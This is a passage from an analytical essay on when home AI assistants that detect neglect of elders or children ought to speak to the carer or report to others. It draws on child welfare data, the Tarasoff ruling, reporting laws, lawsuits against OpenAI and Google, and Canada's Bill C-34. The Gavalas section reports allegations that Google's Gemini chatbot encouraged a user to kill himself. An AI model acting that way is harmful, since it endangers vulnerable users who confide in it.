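Telling someone else against the carer's wishes requires much stronger grounds. The harm must be serious and likely, and speaking to the carer must have failed or be too slow or too dangerous. There must also be good reason to expect that the person told will make the dependent's life better. Health workers interviewed for *Understanding the roles of the healthcare and child welfare systems* weighed similar trade-offs, and one described child welfare services as a "last resort" after other reasonable steps. Telling a trusted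 contact is easier to justify, because the carer has already agreed to it.

Whether child protection services usually make a child's life better is partly a factual question, and the evidence is mixed.

### What happens after a report

In the year to September 2024, American child protection agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals, or allegations of maltreatment. According to Child Welfare Monitor, staff *screened in* 47.1% of them, meaning that they accepted the allegation for a response. In 2017 they had accepted 57.6%. The agencies then reached these outcomes for the children involved:

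| Outcome | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Agency found abuse or neglect | 15.8% |
| Allegation unsubstantiated | 56.2% |
| Alternative response: an assessment and an offer of services, with no finding | 13.9% |
| No allegation about this child, who may be a sibling | 11.8% |
| Other | 2.2% |

According to Children's Rights, the agencies identified 532,228 victims, about 7% of the 7.7 million children named in referrals. CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026), a summary from an association of child welfare organisations, reports that neglect accounted for 65.4% of victims and that babies under one were the largest age group.

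The 7% doesn't measure how often reporters were right, because investigators may find too little evidence and very young children can't describe what happened to them. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a first report predicted later reports and children's development almost as well as a substantiated report did. Definitions also affect the number of confirmed cases. Maine recorded 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, a gap too large to reflect only how parents behave. Finkelhor and Saito (2026) note in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* that overall reports have increased over time while confirmed cases have declined.

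A confirmed case doesn't guarantee help either. Of the 532,228 victims, 296,738 received some kind of service, or about 56%.

An assistant that reported its suspicions would be more like a worried neighbour than a teacher or doctor. Some states require every adult to report suspected maltreatment, while others require it only of certain professionals, so comparing them gives some idea of what happens when more untrained people report. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, examined 204,414 children reported as suspected victims of physical abuse in 2013. They compared 15 states and territories where everyone had to report with 30 where only professionals did.

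Relative to the child population, the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of children reported or cases confirmed. Members of the public made 19.5% of the reports under universal rules and 14.0% elsewhere. Reports were less likely to be confirmed under universal rules, and this difference was almost twice as large for the public's reports as for professionals'. However, the study covered only physical abuse. Ho and colleagues mention earlier research that linked universal reporting to higher rates of confirmed neglect. That finding is closer to Daniel's case and favours wider reporting.

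Child Trends analysed reports from 2019, including reports of neglect, and found no overall relationship between universal reporting and the chance that an agency would substantiate a report. Agencies were less likely to substantiate reports of neglect alone than other reports in states with universal reporting, in states that trained reporters, and in states that let reporters stay anonymous. Neglect therefore seems hard to establish under any of these policies, which suggests that agencies would struggle to substantiate reports from a device that mostly reported missed meals.

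New Jersey requires everyone to report suspected child abuse or neglect. In 2024 the state investigated 94,844 cases and substantiated 2.4% of reports, according to the New Jersey Task Force on Child Abuse and Neglect's *Reforming Mandated Reporting in New Jersey* (2026). The task force recommends limiting the duty to trained professionals and working towards ending anonymous reports. The 2.4% figure partly reflects how New Jersey defines a confirmed case, but the reports burden hotline staff under any definition.

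Home assistants could quickly increase that burden. If assistants in ten million American homes each made one mistaken report every ten years, they would add a million referrals a year, almost a quarter of the current total.

### Families who avoid help

For *Getting Eyes in the Home*, Fong (2020) observed child protection investigations in Connecticut and interviewed mothers, investigators and the professionals who had reported the families. These professionals often didn't think a child was in imminent danger, but hoped the agency would get the family help they couldn't provide themselves. But the agency could also remove children, which frightened mothers even when neither the professional who reported them nor the investigator expected it. The mothers' relationships with the services that had reported them suffered, and some of the damage lasted after the investigation ended.

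Fong wrote that no "Orwellian vision of state cameras inside the home has (yet) come to pass". A commercial camera that automatically reported to the state would come fairly close to that vision.

Fear can also stop parents from seeking help. *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy*, a 2026 review, found 14 studies in which fear of child protection kept pregnant women from disclosing drug or alcohol use. One woman avoided antenatal care altogether. A participant in *Experiences of postpartum mental health sequelae among black and biracial women* admitted answering a questionnaire dishonestly for the same reason. In *Prescribed and Penalized*, a mother wondered whether she should have stopped taking her prescribed opioid treatment while pregnant, even though the agency had screened out the report about her.

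These are mostly interviews with people who had reason to be afraid. They show how fear keeps people from getting help, but not how many children end up worse off because of it. Still, if Daniel thought the assistant might report him, he could simply unplug it or drink in a room without one, and it would lose its chance to talk to him about supper.

### Children whom nobody reports

But much maltreatment never reaches an agency. *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes*, a 2017 trial of training for childcare workers, cites population studies that found the true number of maltreated children to be substantially higher than the official count. It also puts known deaths in the United States at more than 1,640 a year, 70% of them from neglect. States have since reported a fall of about 10% in one year, but Cohen attributes it to changes in policy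 and counting.

Laws that require reporting seem to bring more children to the attention of services. According to *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?*, Canadians who had suffered maltreatment were more likely to have had contact with child protection if they were born after 1965, when Ontario passed the first such law. Reports of child sexual abuse in Western Australia rose almost fourfold after the state introduced a reporting requirement. Ho and colleagues add that annual child deaths in the United States have fallen significantly since reporting laws began. Much else changed over those decades, and contact with an agency does not guarantee protection, but it would be rash to assume that the laws had no effect.

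English guidance also draws on reviews of cases in which children came to serious harm. These found that professionals had missed chances to record information, understand its significance and share it. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* therefore warns professionals not to assume that somebody else will pass on a concern. Someone designing a home assistant might similarly assume that a teacher will notice if Daniel's children are neglected, but if the children are too young for school and nobody visits, there may be nobody else to notice.

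The evidence supports reporting serious danger, especially when nobody else can see it. The case for automatically reporting weaker signs is poor, because agencies already struggle to confirm neglect and frightened families may withdraw.

### From one missed supper to a toddler left alone

The formula for the speaking threshold shows why Daniel's case changes as it gets worse. Suppose, as in Ruth's case, that a mistaken report to an authority does 90 units of harm, while the benefit of a correct report depends on the danger. These values are again only illustrative.

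| Situation | Benefit of a correct report | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| One missed supper | 1 | 99% |
| Weeks of missed suppers | 60 | 60% |
| A toddler alone at home | 900 | 9% |

Suppose nobody has started supper by eight o'clock one evening. The children may have eaten at their grandmother's, or had cereal in a room without a camera. The assistant could mention the time or offer to order food, but it should not tell anyone else.

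By the third such evening in a week, the assistant should voice concern. If the children can get something to eat now, it might do better to wait until the next afternoon, when Daniel is sober and can still change what happens that night. If he says that his wages have run out, the assistant can help him find a food bank. If he says that the children have a hot meal at their after-school club, neglect is less likely. If he admits that he is drinking too much, the assistant can offer to find a service that helps people cut down.

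Suppose a month passes, the assistant has raised the matter twice, and the children still miss supper several nights a week. If Daniel chose his brother as a trusted contact for signs like these, the assistant should message the brother and tell Daniel it has done so. If he chose nobody, it can ask his permission to contact someone.

If Daniel refuses, the assistant should, on balance, keep speaking to him and not report him for missed suppers alone. The table allows a report once the assistant is 60% sure, but it compares reporting only with silence, and a third conversation with Daniel may achieve more. A teacher who sees the children every day can also judge their health much better than an assistant with a kitchen camera. Not reporting is much harder to defend if the children see no other adults. If there is evidence of actual harm, such as a child becoming weak or ill from lack of food,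 the assistant should report him.

One night Daniel falls asleep drunk while his two-year-old is awake in the kitchen. The assistant should wake him loudly, without worrying about tact or privacy. If he doesn't respond, it should call emergency services, because the children have no adult able to look after them and he may need medical help. It should also call Daniel's brother if the brother lives close enough to come at once.

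Finally, Daniel goes out and leaves the toddler alone. The assistant should quickly check whether another adult is there by speaking aloud in the house and ringing Daniel's phone. He may be in the garden, or a babysitter may be asleep upstairs. As with the night-time alerts in homes with dementia, the assistant could correctly detect that the front door opened but wrongly conclude that someone is in danger. The check should take only a minute or two. If nobody answers, the assistant should call for emergency help, even if Daniel has forbidden it to contact anyone. His right to take risks with his own life doesn't count against the call, because its purpose is to protect the child. The law may impose or limit such a duty.

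### When a child confides in the device

Daniel's six-year-old daughter might tell the assistant on the kitchen speaker that she is scared when he drinks, and ask it not to tell him. If she is in danger at that moment, the assistant has to get help. Otherwise, it has to decide what it can honestly promise her.

Secrecy has value to a child. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* (2026), a paper on psychotherapy, describes adolescents in India who avoid counselling and sexual health services because adults there must report child sexual abuse. It also cites American studies in which people were less likely to disclose abuse or suicidal thoughts when they knew about the duty to report. A young child is unlikely to know about this duty and may not realise that a speaker keeps a record.

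The assistant still shouldn't promise to keep the secret, because Daniel holds the account and may be able to read the conversation later. It should tell his daughter this in simple words before she says much more, then help her think of an adult she trusts or connect her to a children's helpline. Children quoted in English guidance ask for adults who notice when something is wrong, listen, and explain their decisions. The assistant can do some of this, but it should not try to investigate. Leading questions can change how a small child describes what happened, and a trained person may need to hear that description later.

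Her words are stronger evidence than an unused cooker, though she could be describing one frightening evening or many. The assistant should not repeat them to Daniel, but it can raise the missed suppers with him using its own observations.

### When the carer may retaliate

Even that could put her in danger if Daniel guessed she had talked. Suppose he shouted at the children for an hour after the assistant's last remark about supper. Speaking to the carer first is normally gentler, but here it could do more harm than telling someone outside the home.

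The Department for Education's *Information sharing duty*, 2026 draft guidance for professionals in England, makes an exception where sharing information would harm the child more than not sharing it. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* likewise asks professionals to tell families what they are sharing when it is safe to do so. Before speaking to a carer, an assistant could also consider whether doing so would be safe and whether it would cause more harm than staying silent. If confrontation looks dangerous, it should not raise the subject or leave a message about it on a shared screen. How well a device could detect violence in the home is a separate question.

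Fear that Daniel will retaliate doesn't make weak evidence any stronger, so the assistant may have to say nothing to him about its concerns and not report him either. It can keep answering the children and help them reach a helpline. But if serious harm is likely, it should tell an authority without warning Daniel first.

### When the carer holds the account

Walter is 81, has dementia and lives with his son Neil, who bought the assistant and controls its settings. After Neil leaves for work at eight, Walter usually has nothing to eat or drink until six. The assistant can detect this, but it sends every alert to Neil.

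The assistant should first help Walter directly. At noon it could tell him that there is a sandwich in the fridge and ask whether he has had a drink. It should also speak to Neil, who may not realise that his father no longer remembers the sandwich. Neil may be exhausted, and accusing him would help neither of them, but he might welcome meal deliveries or a place for Walter at a day centre.

If Neil does nothing, however, the arrangement lets the person responsible for the neglect control who learns of it. Paying for the device doesn't give Neil the right to keep his father's hunger secret. Outsiders already miss most such cases. ACL (2024) cites research that at least 1 in 10 older adults living in the community experience some form of maltreatment each year, and that only 1 in 14 cases is reported.

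Walter should therefore have his own trusted contact, perhaps his daughter, and Neil should not be able to remove her without Walter's agreement. Ideally Walter would choose her while he still had the capacity. Even now he may be able to say that he is hungry and wants her to know, because capacity depends on the particular decision. If his dementia was already too advanced for him to choose when the device arrived, the maker could require the account holder to name a second contact outside the household during set-up. Walter would not have chosen this person, so they would not strictly be a trusted contact, and the assistant should contact them only about serious danger.

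Some carers would dislike this rule and buy a simpler device, which would leave people like Walter with less protection. The maker can reduce that risk by telling carers at the start what would trigger a message and who would receive it. Neil could then ask the same contact for help when he needed a day off.

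## What the law on warning and reporting requires

If Daniel leaves his toddler alone in the house, the assistant should call for help. But in many American states, neither the assistant's maker nor a neighbour who saw the child through a window would break the law by doing nothing.

### No general duty to rescue

In common-law countries, including England, the United States and most of Canada, people generally have no legal duty to help a stranger in danger. In the usual classroom example, a man watches a child drown in shallow water when he could easily have pulled her out. Most people would condemn him, but her parents could not successfully sue him. *If You See Something, Say Something*, Zenor's 2021 law review article on AI in the home, says that Americans generally have no duty to report wrongdoing either. Many other countries do require people to help, and a few American states have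 limited rules. Vermont can fine a bystander up to $100 for not giving reasonable help to someone in grave danger, and Texas and Ohio punish people who fail to report some crimes that cause bodily injury.

The general rule has exceptions. Some relationships carry a duty to act, so a parent who doesn't feed a child may be committing a crime where a stranger would not be. Someone who caused a danger must usually help. A person who starts to help, or promises to, must take reasonable care, especially if others rely on the promise and make no other arrangements.

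A promise could create a duty for the maker of a home assistant. A company that sells Ruth a speaker for playing the radio has not undertaken to look after her. If it sold her daughter a service that checked each day whether Ruth had eaten, and the daughter stopped phoning because of it, a court could well expect the company to run the checks with reasonable care. Medication reminders fall in between. A maker that offers them arguably takes on a duty to deliver them reliably, but that duty doesn't extend to noticing that Ruth ignores them.

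### The Tarasoff case

The best-known exception for people who learn of a danger is the *duty to warn*, a legal duty, first placed on therapists, to protect or warn a third party whom a patient threatens. It arose from a killing in California in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians concluded that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

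Her parents sued the clinicians and the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect other people once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police had known about the threat and had held Poddar, but the court found that they had no such duty because they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff.

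The court first described a duty to warn, but on rehearing chose the broader duty to protect. California wrote the duty into statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, therapists can fulfil it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*).

American states differ on whether therapists have a duty to warn or protect. Lior counts 29 states that require them to do so, 17 that permit it, and four that recognise no such duty. According to a summary cited in Zenor's article, these laws typically require some combination of an explicit threat, an imminent risk of serious physical harm, and a clearly identifiable victim or group.

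### Ruth and Daniel under Tarasoff

Even if courts applied *Tarasoff* to home assistants, it would fit slow decline badly.

| Element | Ruth's missed tablets | The children's missed suppers | The toddler left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relationship | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Serious danger of violence | No violence, and the harm is slow | No violence, and the harm is slow | No violence, but the danger is immediate |
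| Identifiable victim other than the user | No | Yes | Yes |

The special relationship is doubtful in all three situations. A therapist accepts a patient for treatment, has professional training and can often intervene, for example by arranging a hospital admission. The maker of a home assistant mostly sells equipment and subscriptions. A court might decide that a service that talks to Ruth every day and remembers her answers has more than a seller's relationship with her, but no court appears to have done so yet.

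Self-neglect also fails the other two elements, since Ruth threatens nobody and endangers only herself. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not warned a young woman's parents that she might kill herself. A psychiatrist may be liable for treating a suicidal patient carelessly, but that duty comes from the treatment. If a court did extend *Tarasoff* to self-neglect, Ruth would be the endangered person, so the assistant could warn her by voicing concern.

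Daniel's children are easy to identify and are not the user, but Daniel has made no threat, and a missing supper is not an act of violence. The toddler's situation is as urgent as many threats, but it also falls outside the usual wording of the laws on warning. A therapist who learned about either problem would be more likely to have a duty under child neglect laws.

### Who must report neglect

Those laws rely on *mandated reporters*, people who must report suspected abuse or neglect. Most American states give this duty to teachers, health workers, social workers and others who are responsible for children. In most states, failing to report is a misdemeanour, and it can also put a professional's licence at risk. Some states, including Iowa, New York and Ohio, also impose civil liability.

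A duty to report typically arises much more easily than a duty to warn under *Tarasoff*. Reasonable suspicion is usually enough, even without a threat, an act of violence or an identified attacker. A teacher could therefore have to report Daniel over months of missed suppers, though *Tarasoff* would not require his therapist to warn anyone.

Some states require everyone to report. Zenor lists 18 that did so for child abuse in 2019, including Florida, New Jersey and Texas. In such a state, Daniel's brother or a lodger might have to report him. New Jersey may eventually drop this requirement if it follows its task force's advice.

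The rules for adults vary more. Many states extend reporting duties to older and disabled people, but they differ on who must report and whether self-neglect counts. Texas has one of the broadest laws. Under its Human Resources Code, anyone with cause to believe that a person aged 65 or over is suffering neglect must report it. The code's definition of neglect includes failing to provide oneself with the goods or services needed to avoid harm. If Ruth lived in Texas, a neighbour who learned that her missed tablets were harming her could have a legal duty to report it, even though Ruth could refuse any help that followed. In England, the main duties under the Care Act fall on councils. A worried neighbour may contact the council but generally doesn't have to.

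### Whether a device or its maker is a person who knows

A law that requires "any person" to report does not obviously cover a smart speaker. The device is property, so it has no duties and nobody can fine it. The law may cover its maker, though, because American statutes commonly define "person" to include companies. Zenor concludes that a commercial assistant would have no duty to report except in places that punish anyone's failure to report abuse. There, the robot itself might be liable, but the company is more likely to be.

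Deciding what the company knows is harder. The law usually attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. If an employee investigating a software error opens a clip from Daniel's living room and sees the two-year-old alone, the company probably knows it too. The employee now has a reasonable suspicion and, in a state with universal reporting, may have a personal duty to report it.

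The answer is much less clear if nobody opens the clip. Software on the company's servers may have labeled the recording "small child alone in room", but no person has read the label. A prosecutor could argue that a company knows what its own systems have recorded. The company could reply that the label is only a guess, and that its software sometimes reports people in empty rooms. The company's position would be even stronger if the label never left the device.

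In Ruth's case, even a complete record might not give the maker knowledge of neglect. The maker could know that she had left four reminders unanswered without knowing whether she had missed any tablets. A duty based on suspicion would depend on how far a reasonable person would trust the inference of neglect, and courts have little experience of judging inferences drawn from kitchen sounds.

### Zenor's guest or housemate

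Zenor's article begins with a 2017 assault in Albuquerque, New Mexico. A man threatening his girlfriend with a gun asked whether she had called the police, and moments later emergency dispatchers rang the house. Investigators credited an Amazon Echo with making the call. Amazon disputed that the device could have done so, and the woman says "Alexa, call 911" on the police recordings. Zenor asks what should happen if a device could recognise danger without a command.

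The article's answer depends partly on which human role in the home the device most resembles. Under American privacy law, people who invite guests into their home take the risk that the guests will repeat what they see and hear. A home assistant resembles a guest because the household invited it in, but it stays all day like a housemate and can recall everything perfectly. Zenor places it between an acquaintance and a confidant, and predicts that the more human it seems, the more people will expect it to report danger and the less they will forgive it for staying silent.

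In Zenor's view, an AI system certified to counsel patients and provided by a health-care facility might owe those patients confidentiality and have the same duty to report as a human counsellor. A commercial assistant that anyone can buy would have neither duty. Its maker could still create a duty through its terms of service, or face a negligence claim if a court found that the maker owed the user a duty of care.

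Zenor recommends that companies that choose to offer reporting tell users about it, and considers an opt-in programme the most practical choice for a company that mainly wants to avoid liability. An opt-in programme would suit Ruth, who could decide in advance what would justify telling someone. It would work badly for Daniel's children, because the adult who would have to opt in is the one the assistant would report.

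Zenor also asks whether lawmakers should protect companies from lawsuits when their assistants report. Many states already have *permissive reporting* laws, which let people with confidential information report it without facing a lawsuit or professional discipline. In 2019, twelve states also required one kind of business, photo processors, to report evidence of child abuse. Zenor suggests that home AI, which is more likely to encounter such evidence, should perhaps have a similar duty, subject to concerns about privacy and autonomy.

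Immunity would give companies less reason to stay silent, but also less reason to be careful. In Ruth's example, a mistaken report to an authority did 90 units of harm, so the assistant had to be 90% sure before making one. If the maker bore none of that harm but could still lose a lawsuit over silence, its threshold would be close to zero, even though a mistaken report would harm Ruth just as much. A law that granted immunity would therefore need to exclude careless reports, as good-faith requirements try to do for human reporters.

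### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A mass shooting in Canada led to a legal dispute over what AI companies must report. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot six people dead at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over what she had written. It discussed the case internally and decided not to tell the police, because the conversations did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. She got around the ban by opening a second account, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

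OpenAI then voluntarily agreed to change how it refers cases. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured Canada's AI minister that the company would set up a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), consult privacy, mental-health and police experts, and review past cases under new rules (Diab, *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*).

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, where it is headquartered, arguing that it had been negligent in not reporting the conversations. Teachers, students and a principal filed further complaints on 2 September, alleging that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30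 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia sued later that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026), alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

OpenAI first argued that the families' cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In November it asked the judge to dismiss them, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That argument fits a claim about what a chatbot wrote better than a claim that a company failed to call the police. OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s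 ChatGPT logs secret*). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to report.

A ruling against OpenAI would probably have little effect on home assistants. The plaintiffs say that people at the company read violent messages and discussed calling the police. If the maker of Ruth's assistant has only automated records of unanswered reminders, its evidence of danger is much weaker, and the danger is of a different kind.

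### Gavalas v. Google

A second lawsuit is closer to Ruth's case because it concerns danger to the user. On 4 March 2026 a father sued Google over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. The complaint alleges that Gavalas had a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot, and that the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together. The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but that the company never restricted it, even after he uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying.

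The father claims defective design, failure to warn about the product, and negligence. Lior argues that the flags could also support a claim that Google had a duty to protect Gavalas, perhaps by restricting his account or alerting the authorities. When someone is at risk of suicide, there is no separate victim to warn, so Lior suggests that AI companies may need to ask even adult users for an emergency contact.

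If Google loses because Gemini encouraged the suicide, the case will fit the old rule that people must deal with dangers they helped create. That ruling would have little bearing on Ruth's case, because her assistant did not cause her to miss her tablets. A ruling that 38 automated flags gave Google a duty to act would matter far more for home assistants, which could easily produce that many flags about one person in a year.

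### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Section 51 of *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) requires large chatbot services to interrupt a conversation if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. They must then direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person is immediately available.

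The bill requires one form of speaking to the user, but it doesn't require companies to call the police. Under the bill, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must issue guidelines on when companies "should notify" the RCMP that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. Companies must also publish their criteria for contacting the police, "if any", so a company without criteria could apparently comply by stating that it has none. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) interprets the transparency rules as a duty to publish policies and statistics, not to report incidents.

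It is unclear whether the bill covers home assistants. It defines a chatbot service as an AI system available on a website or through an application that can, among other things, simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The blogger arcanistzed argues in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that this wording may miss toys, robots and smart speakers. That concern is reasonable for a device with no app. An assistant that people can also use through an app or website is more likely to be covered, though Parliament could settle the matter by naming devices in the bill.

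Even a covered assistant would have no duty to act on Ruth's missed tablets or Daniel's missed suppers. The crisis rule applies when a user *expresses* an intention or a suicidal thought. Ruth has only stopped doing things, and Daniel has not said he means to hurt anyone. The police guidelines concern acts that would cause death or serious injury to another person, so they do not cover Ruth and fit neglect poorly.

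The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons sent it to its heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. Companies that broke its rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for the most serious offences. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and DLA Piper expects that some provisions could take years to come into force.

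### American laws on chatbots and self-harm

Two American states already have rules similar to the bill's crisis provision. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a similar protocol. People injured when a company breaks the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

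As passed, California's SB 243 exempts a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant if it doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. An early Echo would clearly qualify, but an assistant that remembers Ruth's family, asks how she slept and tells her that her mood has been sinking might not.

Both laws require the assistant to respond to the user, but neither requires it to report to the police or a relative. The duty to respond depends on what the user says. If Ruth told her assistant that she no longer wanted to live, a law of this kind could require it to refer her to a crisis line, but the assistant could stay silent if she stopped eating without saying anything.

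### Arguments over a duty for AI companies

Lior wants courts or legislatures to go further and recognise a narrow duty to protect. A company would have to act when its systems had flagged a user as dangerous and it had enough evidence of a serious risk. It could restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the police or an emergency contact. Lior presents this as a way to decide cases under ordinary negligence law. A court would ask whether the company acted reasonably once it had warning signs, without working out exactly how an AI model produced a sentence or whether software is a "product".

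Lior also thinks the duty would create less conflict for AI companies than it did for therapists. *Tarasoff* forced therapists to break a professional promise of confidentiality, whereas users of general-purpose AI have much weaker legal protection for what they type. This argument is much less persuasive in a home, because Ruth has not chosen to confide her eating habits to anyone, and American law gives people more privacy at home than almost anywhere else.

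Robert Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, opposes compulsory reporting mainly because AI companies lack context. Professionals who assess threats consider a person's history, intentions and access to weapons. An AI company sees fragments of conversation, and violent language may come from a novelist, a gamer or someone venting after a bad day. In Tumbler Ridge, Diab points out, OpenAI did not know that the police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home for several mental-health calls or that hospitals had admitted her involuntarily more than once. It also did not know that officers had seized guns from the household and later returned them to their lawful owner.

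That history weakens the claim that one more report would have prevented the shooting, but a report could still have been useful. OpenAI lacked the context the police had, but it had recent conversations they had not seen. A home assistant, by contrast, may have months of detailed evidence about what Ruth does, but little about why she does it or what her doctor has told her.

Diab's second objection is that companies would report doubtful cases to protect themselves, leaving the police to sort through them. Lior accepts that false alarms would be common because companies have so many users and violent talk is so widespread. Facebook's system for detecting suicide risk led it to contact police for 3,500 welfare checks in 2018, according to Zenor, and the company admitted after the first year that the system had produced too many false positives. Home assistants would add reports based on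 weaker signs from many more ordinary situations. Reports of Daniel's missed suppers would also go to child protection agencies that already struggle to confirm neglect.

Diab also fears that users will stop discussing painful feelings with AI if compulsory reporting means that anything they say might bring the police to their door. Some commentators would instead have companies report to an independent body of threat-assessment specialists, as Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency. Diab agrees that this could reduce over-reporting, but the body would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. Canada's government recognises a constitutional issue of this general kind. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on rights, lists protection against unreasonable search or seizure among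 the rights the bill engages.

Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with governments, police and mental-health experts. But OpenAI was already following its own voluntary threshold when it decided against a referral in 2025. Better advice might have changed that decision, but a company can drop a voluntary rule when it becomes expensive.

Lior's narrow duty seems reasonable for a credible threat that trained staff have reviewed, but it is much harder to justify for neglect that software has inferred from household routines. Diab's objections are strongest in the case of neglect, because the company would have to search people's private lives for signs that often have an innocent explanation.

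### Why a duty to act on knowledge can backfire

The effect of a duty to warn or report depends on whether it covers only what a company knows or also what it *should* know. *Tarasoff* covers both. If lawmakers applied that standard to home assistants, a maker could not defend itself by saying it had never looked at the data. Its lawyers might advise it to monitor every user's home, keep the records for years and report anything doubtful.

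A duty based only on actual knowledge would instead encourage the maker to avoid learning about a user's decline. It could delete sensor readings on the device, drop the software that compares this month with last spring, and employ nobody to review flags. Lior warns that an overbroad duty could push companies to stop monitoring, though courts would probably reject deliberate blindness to serious harm. That may be true when a chatbot company switches off a working safety system, but it would be harder to blame a speaker company for never building a system to count Ruth's meals, especially if it cited privacy.

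A law that required makers to investigate or report every flag could lead them not to run a detector at all. In the worked example, the detector flagged 135 of every 1,000 users, and 40 of those flags were right. With ten million users, it would produce 1.35 million flags, 950,000 of them wrong. The maker could avoid all that work by not running the detector, but then the 400,000 people it would have flagged correctly would not get even a private question from the assistant.

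Laws on child sexual abuse images deal with this problem by separating reporting from searching. American online providers must report such material once they actually know about it, but federal law doesn't require them to look for it. Bill C-34 similarly does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, although regulations could require them to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. This approach protects privacy but misses harm that could be found only by searching. It also works better for images than for neglect, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, while Ruth's kitchen might be quiet only because she is staying with her niece.

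The crisis rules in New York, California and Bill C-34 offer another model, requiring a company to prepare a response to certain statements whether or not it wants to know about them. A chatbot already has to process what the user types, so checking for suicidal statements involves less new surveillance than monitoring a home. A comparable rule for home assistants could apply only where the user has turned on a feature such as medication reminders. The assistant would have to tell the user about a serious and lasting change, and the maker would have to contact someone else only when it had strong evidence that a person who could not get help alone was in immediate danger. Some makers might still remove the reminders to avoid the rule, but they would have less reason to if it usually required a private question to the user rather than a report about them.

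## Telling other people, and privacy inside the home

Few laws require an assistant to tell anyone about Ruth's tablets, but several restrict whom it may tell. Ordinary expectations about privacy also limit this, though they can be hard to put into words. Ruth might happily discuss her blood pressure with a pharmacist she has just met, but be furious if her neighbour brought it up.

### Contextual integrity

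The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains this difference. Under this theory, privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she used the theory to argue that surveillance can violate privacy even in public places.

Nissenbaum's later article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), describes a flow of personal information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which it passes. The condition might be that the person consents, the recipient keeps the information confidential, or the law requires the transfer. Changing just one feature can break a norm. For example, if you tell a close friend about your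 troubled marriage and the friend tells others, the same information reaches different recipients.

Suppose the assistant observes that Ruth has not touched her tablets since Monday. In the table, only the recipient and the conditions change.

| Recipient | Appropriate if | A breach if |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | She set the reminders and is alone | A visitor hears |
| Her daughter | Ruth asked the assistant to tell her | She finds out only because she holds the account |
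| Her doctor | Ruth agrees and the doctor keeps it confidential | The assistant sends it without Ruth's knowledge |
| The device maker | It uses the record to run the reminders | It uses the record to sell her something, or curious staff look at it |
| An insurer | Ruth sends it herself to support a claim | The maker sells it and her premium goes up |

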